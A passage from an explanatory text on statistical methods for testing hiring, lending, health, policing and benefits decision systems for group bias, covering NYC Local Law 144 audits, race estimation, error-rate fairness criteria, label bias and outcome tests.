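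The researchers could also use the records to follow individuals across employers. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% received no recommendations, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. That is only about 20 people, but the excess appeared at every number of applications the researchers examined. Some of the excess may reflect applicants who were poor candidates for all the jobs they chose. When pymetrics ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant received at least 52 recommendations. Selection rates cannot detect harm from repeated rejection, because a group's rate is the same whether the software rejects different members each time or keeps rejecting the same ones.

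### New York City's Local Law 144

The yearly audits under New York City's Local Law 144 use this test. For each hiring or promotion tool, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If a tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Employers must then post the impact ratios and the source of the data in a summary on their websites, as *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains.

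The median can be a poor substitute for the cut-off an employer uses. Two groups may be equally likely to score above the median even though one group has nearly all the highest scores. The published ratio will then be 1, but if the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, that group will get most of the interviews.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe other weaknesses. They work for Eticas, which sells software for these audits, so they have a commercial interest in broader requirements, but readers can check most of their points against the rules. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose audit finds a ratio well below 0.8 can publish the result and keep using the tool. The law also does not specify where the data must come from or how old it can be, and the population breakdowns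 in some published audits do not resemble New York's.

Auditors may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This affects small groups such as Native Americans, and dividing people by both race and sex creates more small categories. New Yorkers of two or more races make up about 3.4% of the city's population, but women in this group make up only 1.8% and men 1.6%. If the applicants resembled the city's population, an auditor could leave both out of the figures that combine race and sex.

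In an example in the city's guidance, a vendor gives an auditor historical data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues read the example as merging all the data before calculating the ratios, which hid the adverse impact in their own pymetrics study. They recommend that regulators and auditors calculate a ratio for each position.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also worry that auditors depend on data from the companies they audit. They suggest that regulators randomly select a small share of audited systems and run those systems themselves to check the data. This would be a useful deterrent, but it requires an active regulator, and the evidence on enforcement so far is discouraging. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) found in *Null Compliance* that the law had limited benefit for ordinary job seekers, partly because the published information was hard to find and use. Employers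 could also decide for themselves whether the law covered their tools.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article by a technology vendor. The city received only two complaints in two years, but this is weak evidence that employers were complying, since applicants may not know that software assessed them or that an audit should exist.

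The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement should lead more employers to publish audits, but it will not make the impact ratios more informative unless the city also changes the rules for calculating them.

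## Testing when group membership is not recorded

To compare selection rates, a tester must know each person's group, but many organisations have no record of it. US lenders can record the race of mortgage applicants, but are generally barred from recording it for people who apply for credit cards, car loans or student loans, as Kallus, Mao and Zhou explain in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019). The ban is meant to prevent lenders from discriminating directly, but it also makes discrimination harder to detect. Health insurers often lack the data because collecting it is expensive and patients fear how insurers might use it.

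When group membership is not recorded, a tester can ask people for their group, link the records to a dataset that contains it, have a trusted third party hold it, or estimate it.

### Asking, linking and using a third party

Asking people their group is the most direct method, but many do not answer, and some are never asked. Most applicants in the pymetrics study had no recorded race, and Bommasani and colleagues note that each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask for it. A survey sent after the decisions can also distort the results if refused applicants are more likely to reply. Suppose half of the invented lender's refused applicants answer, but only a quarter of the approved ones do. The approval rates then appear to be 43% and 29% instead of 60% and 45%, and the impact ratio appears to be 0.68 instead of 0.75.

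*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines whom the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits. The IRS does not record race, but North Carolina's public voter register does for many voters, so the researchers linked the two datasets by name and address. This gave a unique match for 47% of records, about 2.5 million people. Because registered voters are not typical taxpayers, the researchers used the matched records mainly to check their national estimates.

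In the same study, most of the team had no access to names. Treasury economists did the matching in a separate, restricted setting and gave the other researchers anonymised results. A lender could use a similar arrangement. It would send its decisions, labelled with code numbers, to a body that has a record of each applicant's group and returns only totals. That body must not report totals for very small sets of people, since a total for a branch with one applicant reveals that applicant's group.

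Cryptography can let testers count group members without any one body holding the attribute. In secret sharing, each applicant encodes group b as 1 or group a as 0, then splits that number into two random-looking parts. The arithmetic works like a counter that returns to 0 after 9,999. A member of group b might send 7,316 to the lender and 2,685 to a regulator, which add up to 10,001, or 1 on the counter. Neither part reveals anything alone. The lender and the regulator each add up their parts for all approved applicants, and their two totals add up to 450 on the counter, the number of approved applicants from group b. The protection fails if they share the individual parts, and applicants must still be willing to answer. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gave the lack of secure protocols for such measurements as one reason testers estimate membership instead.

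### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two clues, a person's surname and where the person lives, in four steps:

1. Look up the surname in a Census Bureau table to find what share of people with that name belong to each group.
2. Use the census to find what share of each group's total population lives in the person's neighbourhood.
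3. Multiply the two figures for each group.
4. Divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

For two groups, a surname s and a neighbourhood g, the formula is

P(b | s, g) = P(b | s) P(g | b) / [P(b | s) P(g | b) + P(a | s) P(g | a)].

Suppose an applicant's surname gives a probability of 0.3 for group b and 0.7 for group a. The applicant's neighbourhood contains 0.04% of all members of group b and 0.01% of all members of group a. The products are

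group b: 0.3 × 0.0004 = 0.00012

group a: 0.7 × 0.0001 = 0.00007

The probability of group b is therefore 0.00012 / 0.00019, or about 0.63. The surname alone made group a more likely, but adding the address makes group b more likely. Step 2 uses the share of each group that lives in the neighbourhood. Using the share of the neighbourhood that belongs to each group instead would count the groups' overall sizes twice.

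The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) points out that broad categories can break this assumption. The census category "Asian" includes people of Indian and Chinese descent, who have different surnames and tend to live in different places. The method also assumes that the census figures accurately describe the people being tested, but loan applicants, for example, may differ from the general population.

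Researchers disagree about the accuracy of BISG. The CFPB's *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014) cites research in which combining surname and address gave more accurate estimates than using either alone. *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021) describes earlier work on car loans in which BISG estimates differed substantially from other demographic data. Both findings can be right. If people have a 0.63 probability of belonging to a group, and that probability is correct on average, assigning them all to that group still misclassifies 37% of them.

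The Census Bureau's table covers only surnames that appear at least 100 times, and few other countries publish such a table. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces it with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. The lists alone are not enough, since the list of Asian surnames included "Lee" but most Florida voters with that surname are white or Black. The method therefore compares the places where people with similar names live to the places where each group lives, and infers the probabilities of group membership from the match. It was about as accurate as BISG on American voter records, and it also worked for religious groups in Lebanon.

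### How the estimates distort the gap

A tester can use the applicant's probability of 0.63 in two ways. Assignment puts the applicant in group b, the likelier group, and treats this as a fact. Weighting counts the applicant as 0.63 of a person in group b and 0.37 of a person in group a. If pᵢ is applicant i's probability of belonging to group b, the weighted approval rate for group b is

ŝ_b = Σ pᵢŶᵢ / Σ pᵢ.

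The invented lender shows how far apart the results can be. As in the earlier district example, 700 members of group a and 400 of group b live in the north of the city, and 300 and 600 live in the south. The tester knows these totals and each applicant's district, but doesn't know which group any applicant belongs to. So an applicant from the north has a 36% chance of being in group b, and an applicant from the south has a 67% chance.

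Two lending policies produce the same true gap of 15 percentage points. Under the first, the lender approves 75% of northern applicants and 25% of southern applicants, whatever their group. Under the second, it approves 60% of group a and 45% of group b in both districts.

| | Approval depends on district | Approval depends on group |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in the north | 825 of 1,100 | 600 of 1,100 |
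| Approved in the south | 225 of 900 | 450 of 900 |
| True gap | 15 points | 15 points |
| Gap from assignment | 50 points | 4.5 points |
| Gap from weighting | 15 points | 1.4 points |

Assignment treats every northerner as group a and every southerner as group b, so it measures the gap between the districts. Weighting is correct under the first policy because people in the same district have the same chance of approval whatever their group. Under the second policy, it misses nearly all the discrimination because it calculates both groups' approval rates from the district averages.

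Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The applicants had stated their race, so the researchers could compare the true gaps in approval rates with estimates based only on the racial make-up of each census tract, a small area used for census statistics. Assignment overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Weighting fails when white applicants have a higher approval rate than Black or Hispanic applicants in the same tract, and most people lived in tracts where this was true.

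Some testers assign people to a group only if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, and drop the rest. When Chen and colleagues raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of applicants dropped rose from 6.5% to 63%, and the overstatement tended to grow. They warn against treating a low cut-off as the solution, since its error was smaller only because two opposite errors happened to cancel out.

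Chasalow and colleagues prove that assigning people to groups shrinks the measured gap within a single area if names do not affect decisions among people of the same race in that area. If 20% of the people assigned to group a belong to group b, and 10% of those assigned to group b belong to group a, the measured gap is 30% too small, so a 15-point gap would look like 10.5 points. This proof is compatible with the mortgage results, because pooling many areas adds the differences between rich and poor neighbourhoods.

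A tester can sometimes avoid these errors when the decisions are made by software. If the tester has every input and the software does not use A, applicants with identical inputs get the same decision whatever their group. Weighting then gives the right gap in a large sample, if the tester can estimate the probability of each group from all the inputs together. Census tables rarely allow this, because they do not cover inputs such as existing debts.

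Regression can correct the error in weighting, but it relies on a different assumption, that the clues used to estimate group membership have no other connection with the decision. An applicant's address often does have another connection. The tester estimates how much approval changes as the probability of belonging to group b rises from 0 to 1. Under the lender's second policy, approval is 4.5 points lower in the south and the probability is 30 points higher, so the estimated gap is 4.5 / 0.30, or 15 points, which is correct. Under the first policy, the same calculation gives an impossible gap of 165 points.

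McCartan and colleagues rely on surnames for this reason. Their method assumes that surnames do not predict the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same area and share other recorded characteristics. This is more believable than the assumption behind weighting, unless someone discriminates by name. In North Carolina's voter records, the true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 points. The standard estimate was 24.1 points, and theirs was 48.5.

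*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) shows that ordinary regression can serve much of the same purpose. In a partly simulated test on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, the typical error in the Black-white impact ratio fell from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. Some of the improvement may come from also adjusting the race probabilities for applicants' incomes.

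### Reporting a range

A tester who cannot defend any of these assumptions can report the full range of gaps consistent with the data. Kallus and colleagues show how to calculate this range from two datasets that cannot be joined person by person, one containing decisions and the other group membership. Both datasets must contain the same clue to group membership, such as district.

Under the lender's first policy, 825 of the 1,100 northern applicants get loans. At most 700 of these loans went to group a, because it has only 700 members there. At least 425 did, because group b could have received no more than 400. In general, the number of approvals that went to group a in any district lies between

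max(0, approvals + members of a − applicants) and min(approvals, members of a).

In the south, group a received between 0 and 225 approvals. Its total is therefore between 425 and 925 of the lender's 1,050 approvals, and the gap s_a − s_b is between −20 and +80 points. If the applicants' districts were unknown, the range would be −95 to +95. More applications of the same kind would not narrow the −20 to +80 range, but a clue that separated the groups better would.

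Kallus and colleagues tried this on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both to predict race. The ranges included the true gaps, but they were wide and also included zero. The data contained no surnames, which might have narrowed the ranges. In a second study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race so well that the ranges were narrow.

Elzayn and colleagues obtained a more useful range for tax audits by adding assumptions. Weighting gives the lower end and regression the upper end if two conditions hold:

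- Among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often.
- Among taxpayers of the same race, it audits those with a higher estimated probability more often.

The matched voter records supported both conditions. Across about 148 million tax returns for 2014, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. The method of Kallus and colleagues could not show which group the IRS audited more.

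The same approach gives a range of 15 to 165 points for the lender's first policy, and the earlier calculation lowers the upper end to 80. A tester should publish both ranges, −20 to +80 and 15 to 80, and state the assumptions behind the narrower one. If the data are a sample, each end also needs a margin for sampling error. The wider range includes zero, so a reader who rejects the assumptions cannot conclude that either group is at a disadvantage.

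### Objections to collecting or inferring race

The main legal objection to collecting race is that a lender could use it against applicants. The ban gives weak protection against a lender that wants to discriminate, because the lender can estimate race from the names and addresses it already has. The ban also makes tests less accurate. Chen and colleagues describe a compromise in the US rules of the time, under which lenders could ask applicants to state their race voluntarily but could use the answers only to check compliance.

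Estimation raises a different privacy problem, because it overrides the choice of people who left the question blank. They may not know that anyone has guessed their race, and they cannot correct a wrong guess. Testers can reduce the harm by using the probabilities only to calculate totals and deleting the probabilities afterward. This works well for a one-off test but less well for a company that keeps the estimates in its customer files.

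Critics also object to penalties based on estimates. The CFPB used BISG in its case against Ally, a car lender that agreed to a $98 million settlement in 2013. A congressional committee's staff report later called the agency's work "junk science". Critics could point to studies in which the method had overstated known gaps. The mortgage results of Chen and colleagues suggest that assignment causes much of this overstatement, and that weighting would usually understate the gaps. But Fisher and colleagues note that the CFPB's 2014 report did not explain how the agency turned probabilities into a measured gap. So outsiders could not tell from the report whether its estimates were likely to be too high or too low.

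## Comparing errors when true outcomes are known for everyone

A gap in approval rates does not show whether any decision was wrong. To compare a system's mistakes across groups, a tester needs to know each person's group, the decision they received and how their case turned out. The invented lender's table includes that outcome for everyone.

### Two kinds of mistake

The lender can refuse an applicant who would have repaid, or approve one who does not repay. Testers measure these mistakes with three rates:

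true positive rate: TPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1)

miss rate, or false negative rate: FNR = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1) = 1 − TPR

false positive rate: FPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0)

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 540 of 700 (77%) | 414 of 600 (69%) |
| Miss rate | 160 of 700 (23%) | 186 of 600 (31%) |
| False positive rate | 60 of 300 (20%) | 36 of 400 (9%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 780 of 1,000 (78%) | 778 of 1,000 (78%) |

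A tester who compared only overall accuracy would find almost no difference between the groups. The lender refuses more good borrowers in group b but also makes fewer bad loans there, and these differences nearly cancel out.

The gap in true positive rates harms creditworthy members of group b, who are more likely to have to borrow elsewhere on worse terms or go without. It is less clear whom the gap in false positive rates harms. The lender loses money on bad loans, and it makes more of them to group a. If a loan helps even borrowers who default, group a gets more of that help. If default ruins a borrower's credit record, the lender's stricter treatment of group b protects its members. The harm is clearer when a system selects people for punishment or investigation, because a false positive then harms an innocent person.

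Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two criteria based on these rates. Equalised odds requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same in each group:

A system has equal error rates for groups a and b if P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for y = 0 and y = 1, where Ŷ is the system's prediction, Y is the true outcome, and A is group membership. The two groups then have the same false positive rate (y = 0) and the same true positive rate (y = 1), and therefore the same false negative rate.

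Equal opportunity requires this only for y = 1, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. The invented lender fails both criteria because its true positive rates differ by 8 points between groups and its false positive rates differ by 11 points.

A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would always pass both tests. It would fail a test for equal approval rates, because 70% of group a and 60% of group b would repay. But a lender that refused everyone would also satisfy equalised odds, so a tester should report the rates themselves as well as the gaps between groups.

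Both tests work on a black box because they use only A, Ŷ and Y. But Hardt and colleagues prove that systems with different causal structures, which people might judge differently, can produce identical data on these three variables. An error-rate gap therefore does not show what caused it.

### Predictive value and calibration

Error rates describe what happens to people with a given outcome. A bank that buys the lender's loans would want to know the reverse, how many approved borrowers repay. This is the positive predictive value:

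PPV = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1)

The positive predictive value is 540/600, or 90%, for group a and 414/450, or 92%, for group b. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls equal values in both groups predictive parity.

Calibration applies the same idea to scores. It requires people with the same score to have the same rate of the outcome, whatever their group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b), for every score r.

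A stricter version of calibration also requires the score to equal the repayment rate, so that 80% of people with a score of 0.8 repay. To test calibration, a tester usually sorts people into bands of similar scores and compares the groups' repayment rates within each band. Suppose the lender's scores fall into four bands, and it approves the top two.

| Score band | Group a: applicants | Group a: would repay | Group b: applicants | Group b: would repay |
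|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 400 | 380 (95%) | 360 | 342 (95%) |
| High | 200 | 160 (80%) | 90 | 72 (80%) |
| Low | 200 | 120 (60%) | 190 | 114 (60%) |
| Very low | 200 | 40 (20%) | 360 | 72 (20%) |

These scores are perfectly calibrated between the groups, and the lender uses one cut-off for everyone. The PPVs still differ slightly, because more of group b's approved applicants are in the top band.

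Calibration doesn't depend on a cut-off, as *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out. This makes it useful when the software only gives a score and a person decides. But it is a weak safeguard on its own. A lender could give every member of group b a score of 0.60, the group's average repayment rate, without looking at anyone's finances. If members of group a with that score also repaid 60% of the time, the lender would pass the calibration test. With a cut-off of 0.70, it would refuse all of group b.

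### Why the criteria conflict

The invented lender treats people with the same score alike, but it rejects 31% of good borrowers in group b and 23% in group a because their scores fall below the cut-off. Chouldechova's paper, a response to the dispute over the recidivism score COMPAS, shows that such conflicts follow from arithmetic.

Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that would repay. In a group of N people:

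1. pN people would repay, and the lender approves pN × (1 − FNR) of them.
2. For every approved borrower who repays, (1 − PPV)/PPV approved borrowers do not. The number of bad loans is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who would not repay gives the false positive rate.

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups both have a PPV of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4, but their base rates are 50% and 30%. Among 1,000 people from the first group, the system correctly approves 300 of the 500 who would repay and wrongly approves 200 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 40%. Among 1,000 from the second, it correctly approves 180 of the 300 who would repay and wrongly approves 120 of the other 700, a false positive rate of 17%.

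If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, their miss rates and false positive rates cannot both be equal across the groups. The exception is a system that approves some people but never anyone who defaults, since its false positive rate is zero in any group. Equalising the error rates instead makes the PPVs differ. If the invented lender approved 77% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones in both groups, its PPV would be 90% for group a and 85% for group b.

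Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They combine the stricter version of calibration with two balance conditions: people who have the outcome must get the same average score in each group, and so must people who do not. Let those two averages be u and v. In a calibrated group, the overall average score equals the base rate, so

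p = pu + (1 − p)v, which gives v = p/(1 − p) × (1 − u).

For the lender's base rates of 70% and 60%, v would have to equal both 2.33(1 − u) and 1.5(1 − u). This is possible only if u = 1 and v = 0, which means perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, a score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their result applies to human decision makers too.

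Neither proof justifies a gap of any particular size. A lender with better information about its applicants could shrink all the gaps at once. The proofs also don't establish whether the difference in base rates is real or comes from faulty records.

### Choosing which gap to accept

Someone still has to decide which criterion matters most, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation. If the invented lender wanted equal opportunity, it could raise group b's true positive rate to 77% by approving 82 of group b's 190 applicants in the low band. About 49 would repay and 33 would not. Group b's PPV would fall to 87%, and the lender would still refuse members of group a with the same scores, which a court might call disparate treatment.

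Estimating the harm from each mistake can help with the choice. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a heavier penalty to everyone above a risk cut-off. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average penalties is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. The same calculation works for creditworthy applicants who are refused loans. If each refusal costs such an applicant $1,000 in extra interest elsewhere, the average cost across all creditworthy applicants is $310 in group b and $229 in group a. The case for accepting a lower PPV is weaker if refusals cost people little.

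False positive rates also depend on who applies. If another 600 people from group b applied who had no realistic chance of repaying, and the lender refused them all, group b's false positive rate would fall from 9% to 3.6%, even though the lender treated the original applicants the same as before. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. That goes too far where a false positive does serious harm, but a tester should check whether a gap comes from clear-cut cases before attributing it to the system.

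### When the ground truth is wrong

All these tests assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose a panel of experts judges which applicants were creditworthy. Of the 186 good borrowers in group b whom the lender refused, the panel wrongly judges 100 to be uncreditworthy. Group b's true positive rate then appears to be 414/500, or 83%, which is higher than group a's 77%. Because the panel shares the lender's bias against group b, the test makes the lender appear to favor that group.

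A record can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. The best-known case is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for an extra-care programme. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. The algorithm did not receive race as an input.

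The developers had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it did so about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, those costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. A calibration test that used cost as the outcome would therefore have found little sign of bias.

But the programme was meant for people with complex health needs. Obermeyer and colleagues compared scores with health and found that, at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, partly because they had worse access to it. The algorithm had learned to treat lower spending as better health.

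To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of automatically identified patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The number of diagnosed conditions is also an imperfect measure of health, since patients who see doctors less often may get fewer diagnoses. That error would probably make the gap look smaller than it is. Blood tests and blood pressure readings, which depend less on a doctor's judgement, also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

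The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that used the same inputs and training method but predicted a combination of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the original algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want audits to record who chose the target and what alternatives they considered. This is sensible, but a tester can also check the target by repeating the test with a second measure of the outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same hospital's data, each with a different target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when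 the target was total cost, 21.0% for avoidable cost, and 26.7% for active chronic conditions.

Overall accuracy is a poor indicator of faulty labels. In one experiment on recidivism data, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) flipped a fifth of the positive labels in the disadvantaged group. A simple model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive cases and on negative cases) hardly changed, from 0.67 to 0.68. It fell to 0.55 only when all the group's positive labels were flipped.

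In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) look for errors in the labels themselves. They train a model on part of the data, apply it to the rest, and count how often its confident predictions differ from the labels in each group. They developed the method for images in which people outline an object, such as a skin lesion, because annotators may draw looser or tighter outlines on some skin tones. The method doesn't require labels known to be correct, but the model can make systematic errors, so a high count is a reason to recheck the labels by hand.

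### Where complete outcomes come from

For some tasks, such as flagging online comments, people can label every case afterwards. The labellers should not see the system's decision, because it might influence them. Having several people label each case shows how often they disagree.

Testers can also build a dataset for which they know the correct answers. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of software that British police use to search for suspects among photographs taken in custody. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, so the testers knew who was in each one. They ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 images and 3,914 searches for people who were not.

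| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, cut-off 0.8 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| False positive rate, cut-off 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| True positive rate, cut-off 0.9 | 91% | 98% | 87% |

At a cut-off of 0.8, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The higher cut-off removed the false matches but left a gap in how often the software found the right person. False matches can draw innocent people in the database into an investigation, and misses make crimes harder to solve. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police had complained a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

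The volunteers' photographs were generally good, so the error rates could differ for blurred security footage. The software dates from 2020, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that trained users check every match and that the department has bought replacement software.

When checking every case would cost too much, a random sample can be used to estimate the results for everyone. Sweden's social insurance agency used a model to select parents' benefit claims for investigation, and in 2017 it also investigated some claims chosen at random. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* used the results of 5,082 investigations prompted by the model and 1,047 random ones. It used the random cases to estimate how many women and how many men in the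 whole population had made no mistakes. For each group, it then divided the number of people the model had wrongly selected by this estimate to get the false positive rate.

The model wrongly selected women more than 1.7 times as often as men. In the random sample, women did not make more mistakes than men, so a higher base rate could not explain the gap. The model also wrongly selected people with a foreign background 2.4 times as often as people with a Swedish background. Yet its selections were correct 1.2 times as often for people with a foreign background, so a test of predictive parity would have suggested bias against people with a Swedish background.

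The agency replied that being wrongly selected more often was not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always made the final decision. This is unconvincing, as an investigation alone can leave a family without money for food and rent. According to Computer Weekly, the agency has since suspended the model, after Sweden's data protection authority intervened.

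## Testing when outcomes are known only for accepted people

Because of the selective labels problem, the invented lender's records would in practice contain outcomes for the 600 borrowers in group a and 450 in group b, but not for the 400 applicants in group a and 550 in group b that it refused. A tester cannot calculate error rates from these records because each rate also counts refused applicants.

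Group a's true positive rate, for example, is 540 divided by the number of its applicants who would repay. The rate is 100% if none of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, and 57% (540/940) if all of them would have. Group b's rate could be anywhere from 43% to 100%, so the records do not show which group's good borrowers are more likely to get a loan.

A tester can use a model to predict the missing outcomes and then measure disparities across all applicants, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes. The result depends on how accurate the predictions are. If the tester assumes that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones in the same group, the estimated true positive rates equal the approval rates, 60% and 45%. The estimated gap is then 15 points, almost twice the true gap of 8. A model that uses income and debts should do better, but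 the lender may have refused people because of something missing from the tester's data, such as a recent missed payment. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such factors leads to misleading evaluations, and calculates bounds instead.

Another shortcut is to assume a bad outcome for any case that several decision makers consistently reject, which *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) attributes to earlier work. This is a poor choice in a test for bias, because loan officers who share a prejudice against group b would refuse the same good borrowers, and the tester would record those refusals as correct.

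### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed a test that needs no outcomes for refused people. If a lender demands more of group b than of group a, the members of group b who get loans should be better risks, and a larger share of them should repay. The tester compares the groups' positive predictive values as evidence about the lender's cut-offs. The invented lender's figures are 90% for group a and 92% for group b, which suggest a slightly stricter cut-off for group b. The direction reverses when the decision is a burden, such as a police search. If searches of one group find contraband less often, officers seem to search its members on weaker evidence.

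The outcome test has an advantage over regression because the tester does not have to decide which applicant features to hold constant. But it can give the wrong answer because it compares repayment rates, which are averages over everyone approved, while a cut-off determines how risky the weakest approved applicant can be.

Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, give the example of a bank that approves every applicant with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Both groups face the same cut-off, but 71% of borrowers repay in the first group and 64% in the second, because the first group has more members far above the cut-off. The outcome test would wrongly imply that the bank held the first group to a higher standard. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality because borrowers far from the margin affect the averages.

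The invented lender has the same problem if its scores fall into the bands of the previous section. It uses the same cut-off for both groups, but 80% of group b's borrowers are in the top band, compared with 67% of group a's. This explains the whole difference between 92% and 90%. For loan prices, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem by comparing profits instead of default rates.

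*Testing discrimination in practice* suggests that a gap caused by infra-marginality (that is, by people far from the cut-off) is still a reason to ask how those people came to be there, which may uncover unfairness that began before anyone applied.

The outcome test also misses statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker judges individuals partly by accurate averages for their group. Suppose members of group b repay less often than members of group a with the same paperwork, and a lender lowers its estimate for every member of group b accordingly. If the lender applies a single cut-off to these accurate estimates, the weakest approved borrowers in both groups are equally likely to repay, so even a test free of infra-marginality would find nothing. Yet some borrowers who would have repaid are refused loans because of their group. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial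 Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, found evidence of statistical discrimination among New York judges. They conclude that outcome tests cannot rule out every violation of US discrimination law.

### The threshold test

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, try to estimate the cut-offs themselves. They apply their threshold test to police searches of stopped drivers, where nobody learns what an unsearched car contained. For each stop, the tester needs the driver's race, the police department, whether officers made a search, and whether they found contraband. The test assumes that every stop follows the same three steps:

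1. The officer judges the probability p that the driver is carrying contraband. For drivers of one race in one department, these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with one parameter for its average and one that governs its spread.
2. The officer searches if p is at least t, the cut-off for that race in that department.
3. The search finds contraband with probability p.

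The search rate is then the area under the curve to the right of t, and the success rate is the average of p in that area. The tester looks for curves and cut-offs that reproduce both rates.

Very different curves and cut-offs can produce the same search rates and hit rates. In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, officers search 71% of red drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches. For blue drivers, the figures are 64% and 44%. Cut-offs of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers can produce these figures. So can cut-offs of 30% for red and 25% for blue, if the blue drivers' probabilities are more spread out. Officers discriminate against red drivers in the first case and blue drivers in the second, and the tester could not determine which is true by observing more stops.

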